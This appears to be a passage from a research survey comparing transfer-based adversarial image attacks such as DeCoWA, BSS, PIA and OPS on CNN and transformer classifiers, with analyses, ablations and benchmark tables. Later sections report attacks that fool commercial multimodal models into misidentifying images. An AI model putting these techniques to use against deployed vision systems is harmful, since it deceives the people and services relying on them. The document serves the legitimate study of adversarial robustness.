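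They also argue that more varied copies give better transfer, provided the object remains recognisable. In their comparison of earlier attacks, TIM changed the image least and fooled Inception-v3 57.4% of the time, while Admix changed it much more and reached 83.6%. But Admix also averages 15 copies per iteration, compared with five for SIM and one for DIM, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of averaging more copies.

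In an ablation on ResNet-18, SIA fooled seven other networks on 92.1% of images on average, against 59.7% for plain MI-FGSM. Removing any one of the ten operations lowered the average only to between 88.3% and 90.7%, so no single operation is essential. Removing one that moves pixels lowered it by only about one percentage point more, on average, than removing one that changes their values. Applying the operations to the whole image instead of to separate blocks worked less well.

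Block shuffle and rotation (BSR), introduced by Wang, He and colleagues in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), cuts the image into a 2 by 2 grid of blocks, puts them in random order and rotates each by up to 24 degrees, filling the gaps with black. This changes the arrangement of the blocks but keeps their content, except for the corners that the rotation cuts off. Wang, He and colleagues reason that different networks attend to different parts of an object, and that breaking up the arrangement makes a single surrogate attend to different parts too.

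Inception-v3 still classified about 86.8% of the shuffled images correctly. The use of four large blocks helps explain this, because they keep most local shapes whole, unlike the 6 by 6 shuffle that Burgert and colleagues used to disrupt ResNet-50. BSR succeeded on an average of 94.1% of images across 12 pairs of CNNs, compared with 82.9% for Admix. Shuffling and rotation each helped alone, and worked best together. The main tests did not include a transformer.

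SIA preserves the arrangement of the parts and BSR destroys it, yet both greatly improve transfer. Good transfer, at least among CNNs, therefore requires neither preserving the arrangement nor breaking it.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* takes a middle course. Its attack, CWT, also aims to make the surrogate look at different parts of the object, but it objects that BSR often draws attention to the background. For each of 2 by 2 blocks, CWT does the following:

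1. Draw a random factor between 1.0 and 1.3 and shrink the block by it, which removes some fine detail.
2. Enlarge the block until it is bigger than the original by the same factor.
3. Rotate two of the four blocks by up to 26 degrees.
4. Crop each block at a random place to its original size and put it back where it came from.

With a factor of 1.25, a block 112 pixels wide shrinks to 89 pixels, grows to 140, and is cropped back to 112. The crop keeps 80% of the block's width and 64% of its area. The blocks keep their arrangement, but each loses some of its edges, and lines no longer meet where two blocks join.

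### Stretching and shrinking strips

Block stretch and shrink (BSS) also divides the image into blocks, but leaves no breaks between them. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut the width at two random points, at least 35 pixels from the edges and 40 from each other, to make three vertical strips. Each strip gets a random weight between 0.25 and 0.75, which determines whether it widens or narrows, and the total width stays the same. The attack then does the same to the height.

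Suppose the cuts in an image 224 pixels wide are at 70 and 150, so the strips are 70, 80 and 74 pixels wide, and the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying widths by weights gives 21, 48 and 37. Rescaled to a total of 224, these become 44, 102 and 78. The left strip has lost over a third of its width, and the middle one has grown by about a quarter. (The printed formula omits the rescaling and would give strips that fill only about a third of the image, but the text says that the total length stays the same.)

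This is a piecewise-linear warp. In the example, the horizontal displacement grows steadily from zero at the left edge to 26 pixels at the first cut, falls to 4 at the second and returns to zero at the right edge. Horizontal and vertical lines stay straight, while diagonal ones get a kink at each cut. DeCoWA's splines bend horizontal and vertical lines too, so comparing the two attacks helps show whether that bending affects transfer.

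| Attack | What it keeps | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | positions of the blocks | content of each block |
| BSR | most of each block's content | positions and angles of the blocks |
| CWT | positions of the blocks | scale, fine detail and joins between blocks |
| BSS | all the content, its order and its continuity | proportions |
| DeCoWA | order and continuity, if the warp is mild | proportions and straight lines |

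Liu, Ye and colleagues compared the attacks at the usual budget of 16, giving each 21 copies per iteration. The table gives average success rates on five other CNNs and five transformers, calculated from the results for individual targets. OPS, explained below, combines many transformations.

| Attack | Inception-v3 to CNNs | Inception-v3 to transformers | DenseNet-121 to CNNs | DenseNet-121 to transformers |
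|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 80.5% | 50.5% | 91.0% | 64.4% |
| DeCoWA | 82.7% | 55.6% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| OPS | 83.7% | 53.2% | 94.8% | 74.6% |
| SIA | 90.0% | 65.3% | 94.6% | 70.8% |
| BSS | 93.8% | 74.4% | 96.9% | 84.1% |

BSS beat DeCoWA on every unseen target, by 15 to 19 points on average for transformers, with half the gradient computations. A warp can therefore improve transfer greatly without bending any horizontal or vertical line. BSS also generally did better with 10 to 401 copies, most clearly below 40. On three networks trained on adversarial images from other models, BSS succeeded 89 to 95% of the time, compared with 76 to 86% for DeCoWA.

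The tuning in this comparison favours BSS. The team chose BSS's settings by their average success on the same 11 networks that later served as targets, although with a different surrogate. They also ran the other block attacks with the number of cuts that suited BSS, whereas BSR's paper recommends fewer. This tuning probably explains only a few points of BSS's 15-to-19-point lead.

The gain from DeCoWA to BSS doesn't look specific to transformers. It multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3 to 2.4 on transformers and by 3.0 to 3.2 on CNNs. The success rate rose by more percentage points on transformers, again because CNNs had little room left for improvement.

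An ablation with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 30 copies shows which parts of BSS matter:

| Version | Five CNNs | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|
| No stretching | 51.5% | 27.8% |
| One axis, cuts anywhere | 92.7% | 71.6% |
| One axis, cuts kept apart | 92.8% | 70.8% |
| Both axes, cuts anywhere | 92.5% | 74.8% |
| Both axes, cuts kept apart | 96.7% | 82.5% |

Stretching along one axis provides most of the benefit. Keeping the cuts apart makes no difference when stretching along one axis but adds 7.7 points on transformers when stretching along two, perhaps because two sets of very thin strips distort the object too much. This is direct evidence that a deformation constraint can improve transfer, though the constraint here is a fixed geometric rule, while DeCoWA's is based on a loss.

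Liu, Ye and colleagues explain their results by saying that the copies need both varied attention maps and intact global meaning. They argue that BSR and SIA lose too much meaning, while DeCoWA varies attention too little. Their evidence consists of heat maps of example images on ResNet-18, so it has the same weakness as the bird photograph in the DeCoWA paper.

### Early responses in a CNN and a transformer

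The July 2026 revision of the same paper replaces this explanation with a new one, tested on 1,000 images. The revised attack combines the stretching with a random change of perspective. The team fed the same 21 copies of each image to ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. They recorded the responses at an early convolution of the CNN and in the first block of the transformer, then measured how much the responses to each pair of copies differed.

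This gives a table of differences for each network. If two copies differ by 0.4 in the CNN and by 0.1 in the transformer, the gap for that pair is 0.3. A small average gap means that the differences are about the same size in both networks. The correlation measures whether the pairs that differ most in one network also differ most in the other. The last column gives the average success rate of attacks from ResNet-18 on five transformers, also with 21 copies.

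| Attack | Average gap | Correlation | Success on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching and perspective | 0.055 | 0.917 | 80.9% |
| SIA | 0.116 | 0.802 | 63.8% |
| OPS | 0.126 | 0.928 | 68.5% |
| CWT | 0.134 | 0.919 | 73.2% |
| DeCoWA | 0.193 | 0.870 | 65.9% |

The revised attack has the smallest gap and the highest success rate, but neither the gap nor the correlation predicts success well among the other attacks. SIA has the second-smallest gap but the lowest success rate, and OPS has the highest correlation but transfers less well than CWT. A small gap can also result from weak transformations. For example, 21 identical copies of an image would produce no differences in either network, so the gap would be zero.

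DeCoWA's large gap fits poorly with Lin and colleagues' claim that warping makes a CNN imitate a transformer. The two networks' early layers respond less alike to DeCoWA's warps than to any other transformation in the table. This doesn't refute the claim, because transfer depends on gradients through the whole network, and the test didn't compare those gradients.

The change of perspective contributes to these figures but doesn't seem to explain the attack's success. With 21 copies and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the revised attack averaged 74.2% on transformers, while stretching alone averaged 74.4%. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the averages were 82.1% and 84.1%.

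### Learning which transformations to use

An attacker can choose among existing transformations instead of designing a new one. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the choice change during the attack. Its motivating experiment used five operations (cropping, rotation, shuffling, scaling and mixing in another image), none of which is a warp. In attacks transferred from ResNet-18 to nine other models, the best operation differed between images and between iterations. Even with one operation per iteration, ten iterations allow $5^{10}$ sequences, or nearly ten million.

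The experiment shows that the choice matters, but it probably exaggerates how much an attacker can gain. Its best sequences are the winners of many trials, as judged by their results on the targets, which a transfer attacker cannot see. L2T has to choose with the surrogate alone. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw several sequences of operations, using a list of probabilities with one entry per operation.
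2. Apply each sequence to a copy of the current image, average the gradients and update the image as in MI-FGSM.
3. Compute the surrogate's loss on transformed copies of the new image.
4. Raise the probabilities of the operations in the sequences with a high loss, then start the next iteration with the new list.

For an operation $o$, the change in step 4 is proportional to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} J(f(\varphi_l(x_t)), y) \, \frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o},$$

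where $\varphi_l$ is one of the $L$ sequences, $P(\varphi_l)$ is its probability and $p_o$ is the probability of the operation. Because $P(\varphi_l)$ is the product of the probabilities of its operations, a sequence affects only the operations it contains.

L2T favours transformations that raise the surrogate's loss, while DeCoWA adjusts its warps to lower it. A high loss may mean that a transformation exposes a weakness other networks share, or only that it has made the object unrecognisable. Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that some combinations destroy information a transferable attack needs. DeCoWA's rule avoids such combinations but may also undo useful variety. Running both rules on the same set of warps would show which effect matters more, but nobody seems to have done this.

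### Random combinations and noise

OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), draws transformations at random in every iteration and chains up to four together, without learning anything about the image. Before transforming a copy, it adds random noise of between half and three times the perturbation budget, or 8 to 48 on the usual scale. By default, it uses five noise patterns with five transformations each, plus the unaltered image, so ten iterations need 260 gradients.

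The pool contains common data augmentations, SIM's rescaling, and DIM's random resizing and padding. The main paper doesn't name a warp among them. It reports that DIM alone did better than OPS when computation was limited, because most of the other operations are less effective than random resizing. A good geometric transformation can therefore outperform a larger mixture when there are few copies.

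The table gives average success rates with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, calculated from the results of Guo and colleagues for individual targets.

| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | 90.7% | 62.7% |
| SIA | 91.9% | 63.9% |
| DeCoWA | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| L2T | 92.4% | 68.9% |
| OPS, 260 gradients | 92.6% | 72.6% |
| OPS, 1,010 gradients | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| OPS, 9,010 gradients | 98.2% | 86.2% |

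DeCoWA does slightly worse than SIA on CNNs but 6.3 points better on transformers. Higher overall strength can't explain this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that warping particularly helps transfer between model families. Most of the difference on transformers comes from ViT, where DeCoWA leads by 13.6 points, compared with about 3 on Visformer and Swin.

The revised study by Liu, Ye and colleagues found the same reversal with ResNet-18, though the lead on transformers was only 2 points. Its results with a ViT surrogate also fit the pattern, with SIA beating DeCoWA by 9 points on other transformers (89.1% against 79.9%) but by only 2 on CNNs (80.2% against 77.9%). But with Inception-v3, SIA was well ahead on both families. The pattern may reflect a weakness of SIA rather than a strength of warping. SIA's flipped and darkened blocks may suit networks similar to the surrogate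 and help less with others.

### Transformations as samples of neighbouring models

Guo and colleagues argue that transformations help because computing an attack on altered models should help it generalise to new models, just as training a model on altered images helps it generalise to new images. They treat both transformations and noise added to the input as ways of altering the surrogate.

To say how close two models are, they first define a model's average loss over all images, then take the difference between two such averages:

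$$F(h) = \int J(h(x), y) \, p(x) \, dx, \qquad d(h_1, h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)|.$$

Here $h$ is any function that turns an image into class scores, and $p(x)$ describes how common each image is. If the surrogate and the targets are all good classifiers, their average losses lie between zero and a small number $a$. Any two of them are then less than $a$ apart, so every target lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate. Ideally, the attacker would average the attack over that neighbourhood. OPS approximates this by sampling transformations and noise. If the surrogate's output can't change abruptly, small amounts of noise are certain to produce nearby models.

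The proof is correct, but we can infer very little about transfer from the distance it uses. If one classifier gets only the first five of ten images right and another gets only the last five right, with equal confidence, their average losses are the same. Their distance is therefore zero, although they disagree about every image. A ResNet and a ViT can also have a distance of zero without sharing any weaknesses.

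The theory therefore doesn't explain transfer to either similar or different architectures. It places all accurate models in one neighbourhood without explaining why attacks transfer to some more easily than others. It also doesn't show that the sampled models resemble the targets. The sampled models all use the surrogate's weights, so they may be concentrated in one part of the neighbourhood, far from the transformers. A more useful distance would compare how models respond to attacks, as Hwang and colleagues' transfer-based similarity score does.

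The experiments suggest that sampling helps on both families, but more on models similar to the surrogate. Increasing OPS from 260 to 9,010 gradients multiplied the odds of success by about 4.3 on the three CNNs and 2.4 on the four transformers. On ViT, success rose from 58.7% at 260 gradients to 71.2% at 1,010, but going to 9,010 added only another 5 points. One would expect this levelling off if all the copies shared a bias.

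Guo and colleagues found a sharper limit when attacking networks that classify 3D point clouds. More sampling raised success on most targets but lowered it on Point-PN, whose design differs greatly from the others'. The transformations were mostly rigid movements, which may have made the sampled models too similar.

*The Ultimate Combo* gives an explanation based on smoother gradients rather than neighbouring models. It shows that some augmentations make the surrogate's gradients change less from one iteration to the next, and for Gaussian noise it proves a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. A smoother gradient should depend less on small irregularities in the surrogate's class boundaries, which is close to the argument about flat maxima. This explains the benefit of noise in OPS more directly than a distance between average losses does, but it too predicts better transfer in general.

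### The cost per image

In timings from August 2026, SIA and BSR took about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per image, OPS about 6.3 and L2T about 8.1. OPS and L2T, which combine many transformations, thus take roughly eight to eleven times as long as the simple block attacks. L2T also needs a lot of memory, so Guo and colleagues had to process two images at a time instead of the usual 32.

Seconds are a poor measure of computation, however, because they depend heavily on how the code processes the copies. The revised study by Liu, Ye and colleagues timed several attacks with 21 copies per iteration:

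| Attack | Gradients per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching and perspective | 210 | 0.39 |
| SIA | 210 | 0.43 |
| CWT | 210 | 0.67 |
| OPS | 210 | 2.02 |
| DeCoWA | 420 | 4.72 |

OPS took nearly five times as long as SIA for the same number of gradients. The published code for OPS and DeCoWA processes the copies largely one after another, while the code for the three faster attacks processes them together and uses more memory as the number of copies grows. A better implementation could probably remove much of the difference, but DeCoWA would still need two gradients per copy.

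DeCoWA did worse than stretching and perspective even with more computation. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, stretching and perspective fooled the five transformers on 75.4% of images using ten copies, or 100 gradients. DeCoWA fooled them on 68.3% using 26 copies, or 520 gradients.

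## The 2026 test of bending against changes of perspective

The attacks that outperformed DeCoWA by stretching or rearranging the image differ from it in several ways, so their results don't show whether bending itself is a weakness. Liang, Cao and Xiao tested this more directly in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (August 2026). They compared four geometric transformations, each at its best strength, in the same MI-FGSM loop. The two that bend straight lines did worse than the two that don't.

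### Changing the perspective

Their own attack, PIA, makes each temporary copy look like a flat print of the picture seen from a different angle. A 3 by 3 matrix with entries $h_{ij}$ describes the change, and a point at $(u, v)$ moves to

$$u' = \frac{h_{13} + h_{11}u + h_{12}v}{s}, \qquad v' = \frac{h_{23} + h_{21}u + h_{22}v}{s}, \qquad s = 1 + h_{31}u + h_{32}v.$$

The numerators shift, rotate, stretch or shear the picture, like the affine part of a spline. The perspective comes from the shared denominator $s$. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are zero, the denominator is 1 everywhere and the map is affine. Otherwise the denominator varies across the picture, and some parts shrink more than others. For example, suppose the coordinates run from 0 to 1, $h_{31}$ is 0.5, and the rest of the matrix is the identity. Points at $u = 0$, 0.5 and 1 then move to 0, 0.4 and 0.67. The half of the picture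 that starts at $u = 0$ becomes 0.4 wide and the other half 0.27, while the edge at $u = 1$ shrinks to two-thirds of its height. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel lines can converge, like railway tracks in a photograph.

The ninth entry is always 1, which leaves eight degrees of freedom. Four corners with two coordinates each give eight equations, so the attack can choose new positions for the corners and solve for the matrix. It moves each corner at random, by up to $\delta_{max}/2$ of the image's height and width. With the default $\delta_{max}$ of 0.6 and an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the limit is 0.3 × 299 = 89.7 pixels in each direction. Suppose the random factors for the top-left corner are 0.5 vertically and −0.8 horizontally. The products are 44.85 and −71.76, and the formula drops the fractions, so the corner moves 44 pixels down and 71 to the left. The attack then crops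 the part of the image that lies outside the original frame.

PIA mixes these changes of perspective with simpler transformations:

| Corners drawn at random | Rule for the other corners | Result | Degrees of freedom | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | change of perspective | 8 | 40% |
| 3 | complete a parallelogram | affine map | 6 | 30% |
| 2, diagonally opposite | complete an upright rectangle | shift, and stretch along each axis | 4 | 20% |
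| 1 | move by the same amount | shift | 2 | 10% |

Liang and colleagues justify the mixture by proving that four independent draws produce an exact parallelogram only about 14 times in a million. That figure is correct but overstates the gap, because a nearly affine map has nearly the same effect as an affine one. When four corners move independently, an affine map accounts for three-quarters of their squared movement on average. The mixture also changes how strong the transformations are, because the fourth corner of a parallelogram can move up to three times as far as the limit on the other three.

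PIA averages gradients over 20 copies of the image in each of ten iterations, so it computes 200 gradients per image, compared with 300 for DeCoWA. The perturbation budget is the usual 16/255.

### More freedom without bending

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the mean success rate over eight targets rises with the transformation's degrees of freedom, from 73.6% for shifts to 80.7% for full changes of perspective. One of the eight targets is ResNet-50 itself, on which all of these attacks succeed every time. The last two columns exclude it and give separate averages for the CNNs (DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2) and the transformers (ViT, LeViT, ConViT and PiT).

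| Transformation | All eight targets | Three unseen CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 49.5% | 73.4% | 19.0% |
| 2 degrees of freedom (shift) | 73.6% | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| 4 (shift and stretch) | 75.2% | 97.5% | 52.4% |
| 6 (affine) | 76.9% | 98.8% | 54.6% |
| 8 (perspective) | 80.7% | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| Mixture of all four (PIA) | 82.9% | 99.3% | 66.4% |
| DeCoWA | 77.2% | 98.3% | 55.6% |

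Plain shifts already provide most of the gain, raising success on transformers from 19.0% to 50.3%. This counts against Lin and colleagues' argument that shifts bring little benefit against transformers because they exploit a property of convolution. Their evidence included TIM, which averages only 26.3% on these four transformers, but that may be due to its blurring shortcut and short distances rather than shifting itself. DeCoWA beats plain shifts by about 5 points on transformers but uses 50% more gradient computations.

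Attack success increases most between 6 and 8 degrees of freedom. Liang and colleagues checked this increase by sampling all four corners independently and then setting the perspective terms, $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$, to zero. Success on transformers fell from 62.0% to 54.8%, almost exactly the affine result, so the perspective terms do contribute.

Changes of perspective don't seem to help attacks on transformers in particular. Going from shifts to full perspective lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on transformers and 3.2 on CNNs, but the CNNs had little accuracy left to lose. Correct answers fell by four-fifths on the CNNs, from 121 to 24 out of 3,000, and by about a quarter on the transformers, from 1,988 to 1,521 out of 4,000.

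### Splines and elastic deformation

More degrees of freedom did not guarantee a higher success rate. The thin-plate spline in this test has 18, from the usual 3 by 3 grid of control points. Liang and colleagues tried maximum displacements from 0.05 to 0.5, and the best mean success rate, at about 0.25, was below 75%. Elastic deformation, which draws a random displacement for every pixel and then smooths the field, stayed below 70% at its best strength. Affine maps peaked at about 76% when the corners could move by 0.3 of the image width, the same distance as in PIA.

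The differences are clearest on ConViT, the hardest of the eight targets to fool with attacks from ResNet-50. ConViT is a transformer with a mild built-in bias toward the local patterns that convolution detects.

| Transformation | Bends straight lines? | Success on ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | no | 13.7% |
| Elastic | yes | 23.0% |
| Shift | no | 36.4% |
| Thin-plate spline | yes | 37.5% |
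| DeCoWA | yes | 41.1% |
| Affine | no | 41.3% |
| Perspective | no | 49.3% |

The tuned spline barely beats a plain shift here. DeCoWA and the affine map perform practically the same, since PIA's success rate on ConViT had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. A good part of MI-FGSM's 13.7% may come from images the model gets wrong even without an attack, since the ConViT-B version misclassified 5.6% of unaltered images in tests by Lin and colleagues.

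### Does bending make gradients unreliable?

Liang and colleagues explain the result by saying that splines and elastic warps bend straight lines and distort objects, which makes the gradients unreliable. They infer this from the success rates and don't measure the gradients.

Other results in the same paper don't fit this explanation well. BSR cuts every line that crosses a block boundary and rotates the pieces, and SIA turns some blocks upside down. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BSR averaged 77.1% and SIA 76.0%, both above the plain spline. SID, which resizes the image at several scales and blends parts of the copies, reached 82.2%, almost the same as PIA. An attack can do well without keeping lines straight. Keeping them straight also isn't enough, since affine maps do that but beat the spline by only a point or two.

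The spline may instead do worse because it shifts the whole picture too little. The overall shift is roughly the average movement of the points that define the transformation. If the points move independently, the average is typically half as large as a single movement for the four points of a change of perspective, and a third as large for the spline's nine. With the same limit on each point, a change of perspective therefore shifts the picture about 50% further than a spline does. Since shifts alone provide most of the gain, this could matter a lot. Raising the spline's limit increases both the shift and the bending, so tuning the limit can't separate their effects.

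A better test would give every copy the same kind of random perspective change, then add a bend that starts at zero and gets gradually stronger. If attacks succeeded less often as soon as the bending began, the bending itself would be the problem. If they succeeded more often at first, mild bends would be adding useful variety, and the plain spline's problem would be that it combines them with too little global movement.

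Reliability can also be measured by computing the averaged gradient from two independent sets of 20 copies and checking how closely the two directions agree. But agreement alone doesn't make an attack transfer. Plain MI-FGSM computes the same gradient every time from a given image, yet it transfers worst of all.

### What the inner step might add

The plain spline lacks DeCoWA's inner step, which adjusts each random warp to lower the surrogate's loss. DeCoWA scored 77.2% overall against less than 75% for the plain spline, and 41.1% against 37.5% on ConViT. The inner step may not explain the whole difference, because DeCoWA also draws its offsets from its own range and uses 15 copies with two gradients each, whereas PIA's default is 20 copies with one. The tuning favours the plain spline, because Liang and colleagues chose the spline's strength based on its success on the same eight targets.

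Repeating the spline sweep with the same grid and initial offsets would allow a comparison missing from the DeCoWA experiments, between refined warps, unrefined warps and twice as many unrefined warps. A fourth version would change each spline by a step as long as the refinement step but in a random direction, to show whether the direction matters. Whole curves of success against displacement would be more informative than any single setting. If refinement only makes the warps milder, the refined curve should peak at a larger displacement than the unrefined curve, but its peak should be no higher. If refinement removes harmful distortion and keeps useful variety, the refined curve should have a higher peak than the other three. Choosing each version's displacement on one group of targets and reporting its success on another would keep lucky choices from inflating the results.

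The same step could refine the four corners of a perspective change. If it helped there too, its benefit wouldn't depend on undoing bends.

### How strong the distortion should be

Liang and colleagues also varied $\delta_{max}$ in PIA itself, with the mixture of transformations held fixed:

| $\delta_{max}$ | Largest random corner movement | All eight targets | Three unseen CNNs | Four transformers |
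|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 pixels | 76.2% | 98.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 44 pixels | 79.6% | 98.8% | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | 74 pixels | 81.8% | 99.2% | 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 89 pixels | 82.9% | 99.3% | 66.4% |
| 0.7 | 104 pixels | 82.1% | 99.3% | 64.8% |
| 0.9 | 134 pixels | 78.1% | 98.2% | 57.6% |

Weak distortion makes the copies too similar, so the perturbation can still depend on details of the surrogate. Strong distortion pushes parts of the object out of the frame or squeezes them until the surrogate's gradient has little to do with the original picture. Every deformation constraint, such as a limit on corner movements, a minimum width for BSS's strips or DeCoWA's inner step, has to balance variety against recognisability. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often ResNet-50 still recognises the distorted copies, which would test it directly.

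Once $\delta_{max}$ exceeds 0.5, the random draws can also place one corner inside the triangle formed by the other three. The denominator in the formula then reaches zero somewhere inside the image, and the map tears it apart. Such draws are very rare at 0.6 and still uncommon at 0.9, so they probably explain only a little of the fall.

Between 0.4 and 0.8, the mean stays within about 2 points of its maximum, so a fixed limit doesn't need precise tuning. An adaptive constraint such as DeCoWA's could still do better if the best strength differs a lot between images. For example, a movement that is harmless when the object fills the frame could remove a small object near the edge. Average success rates can't show how common such cases are.

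PIA's lead over SID with ResNet-50 is only 0.7 points, which could be due to tuning. Changing $\delta_{max}$ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers PIA's score by 1.1 points, and the team chose 0.6 using the same surrogate, images and targets as in the comparison. Tuning is less likely to explain PIA's lead over DeCoWA, which is 5.7 points with ResNet-50 and 3.0 to 4.5 points with three other CNN surrogates.

### Purification defences

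A purification defence tries to remove the adversarial pattern before the classifier processes the image. Liang and colleagues tested three of them in front of ViT and ConViT. HGD is a network trained to restore clean images from attacked ones, NRP is a similar purifier trained without labels, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model to remove the perturbation. The table gives attack success rates on ViT, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

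| Attack | No defence | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 45.6% | 29.6% | 36.9% | 24.5% |
| BSR | 48.8% | 34.0% | 37.3% | 26.0% |
| SID | 58.1% | 34.3% | 42.3% | 31.0% |
| PIA | 60.0% | 36.8% | 42.5% | 30.2% |

DiffPure roughly halves every attack's success rate, and on ConViT it reduces PIA's from 54.3% to 27.7%. PIA stays ahead of SIA and BSR under all three defences, but its lead over SIA shrinks from 14.4 points to between 5.6 and 7.2. The success rates after purification may overstate the attacks' remaining effect, because purification can itself make a classifier err and the paper gives no error rates for purified clean images.

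The defence tests don't include DeCoWA. A perturbation that survives warping might also survive a purifier that smooths or redraws the image, but these results can't confirm that.

### Multimodal language models

Liang and colleagues also sent attacked images to Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, three models from 2024 that answer questions about images. They used 100 images and kept ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the closed version of the test, they asked whether the image was a photo of the correct object and counted "no" as a success for the attack. In the open version, they asked what the main object was and used Claude 3.5 to judge whether the answer named the correct label or a synonym.

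| Attack | Qwen2-VL (closed / open) | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 83 / 70% | 49 / 68% | 40 / 54% | 57 / 64% |
| SID | 85 / 72% | 54 / 72% | 39 / 54% | 59 / 66% |
| PIA | 87 / 73% | 56 / 76% | 43 / 58% | 62 / 69% |
| PIA mixed with SID | 89 / 79% | 59 / 79% | 50 / 67% | 66 / 75% |

These rates look high for a perturbation computed on one old CNN, and some of the successes are probably not due to the attack. ImageNet's labels are often very specific, such as a particular breed of dog, so a model that answers "a dog" might fail the open test even on the clean photograph. The paper reports neither the models' answers to unaltered images nor a result for plain MI-FGSM, so the table ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much they reduce accuracy. PIA's lead over SID is about eight or nine answers out of 300 in each version of the test. The team didn't try DeCoWA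 on these models.

Results on 2024 models may not carry over to newer ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests an attack that alters both a picture and its caption before a model judges whether the two match. The attack succeeded about 73% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and mini, but only 35% on GPT-5 nano and 50% on GPT-5 mini. The three rival attacks tested also succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models.

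Stronger surrogates can make up for this, even in the harder targeted setting, where the model must describe a scene the attacker chose. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Its attack aligns the image with the chosen scene in several of the encoders' late layers instead of only the last. It succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4. An earlier attack with the same surrogates averaged 36.2%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a best success rate of 93% on a group of models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying the target while building the attack.

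*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent work for warping because it compares input transformations. Its targeted attack uses five surrogate encoders and the usual perturbation budget of 16. In August 2026, the attack succeeded on 55.7 to 61.4% of images for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

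In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, the same attack averaged 67.5% with no input transformation and 85.5% with random changes of brightness and colour balance. Admix came second with 81.8%, ahead of SIA and DIM, which both move pixels. Geometric changes were therefore not the most useful here, though Jia and colleagues tested neither a smooth warp nor a change of perspective. Their surrogates also included several vision transformers, which are probably closer to the image encoders of commercial models than ResNet-50 is. If geometric changes help mainly by making up for an unsuitable surrogate, they would help less here. Running PIA and DeCoWA with both kinds of surrogate against the same models would test this explanation.

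## How warping ranks when all attacks run under one protocol

Most comparisons between DeCoWA and other attacks come from papers that introduce a new attack, each using different images, targets and settings. Wang and colleagues built a common benchmark to replace these comparisons. In the February 2026 version, DeCoWA ranks third of 19 input transformations. It ranks second on unseen CNNs but only sixth on transformers, even though it was designed to transfer between the two families.

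### The design of the benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred attacks and sorted them into six categories, according to whether they change how gradients are computed, transform the input, replace the loss, modify the surrogate, use several surrogates at once or train a generator. The benchmark uses the 1,000 competition images on which Lin and colleagues tested DeCoWA, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and a perturbation budget of 16. Untargeted attacks run for ten iterations and targeted ones for 300.

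The usual surrogate is ResNet-50. The targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. An attack's overall score is its average success rate over all 13 targets.

The field needed a common protocol because a new attack can look like progress if its paper leaves out the strongest older attacks of the same kind. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 attack that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averages 52.7%. AI-FGTM, published a year later, averages 36.3%, below even plain MI-FGSM (38.3%). Among input transformations, DEM (2020) averages gradients over several of DIM's random resizings and scores 68.1%. Seven of the 15 transformations listed after it score lower, including one from 2023 that reaches only 39.7%. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that compare input transformations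 only with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

Wang and colleagues also point out that several studies test images with fractional pixel values. For example, one step of 1.6 takes a pixel from 120 to 121.6, which an image file can only store as 122. They therefore recommend saving the images in a standard format before testing them.

### DeCoWA on CNNs and on transformers

The table gives average success rates for the seven best input transformations and for MI-FGSM. The family averages are calculated from the results for individual targets and exclude the surrogate. STM, the only method not introduced earlier, mixes the image with a copy of itself in a different artistic style.

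| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| L2T | 93.3% | 79.6% | 59.2% | 76.4% |
| DeCoWA | 96.9% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| BSR | 94.4% | 77.1% | 54.3% | 74.0% |
| STM | 89.1% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 73.0% |
| SIA | 90.0% | 74.2% | 51.7% | 71.1% |
| S2IM | 86.1% | 67.8% | 53.1% | 68.7% |
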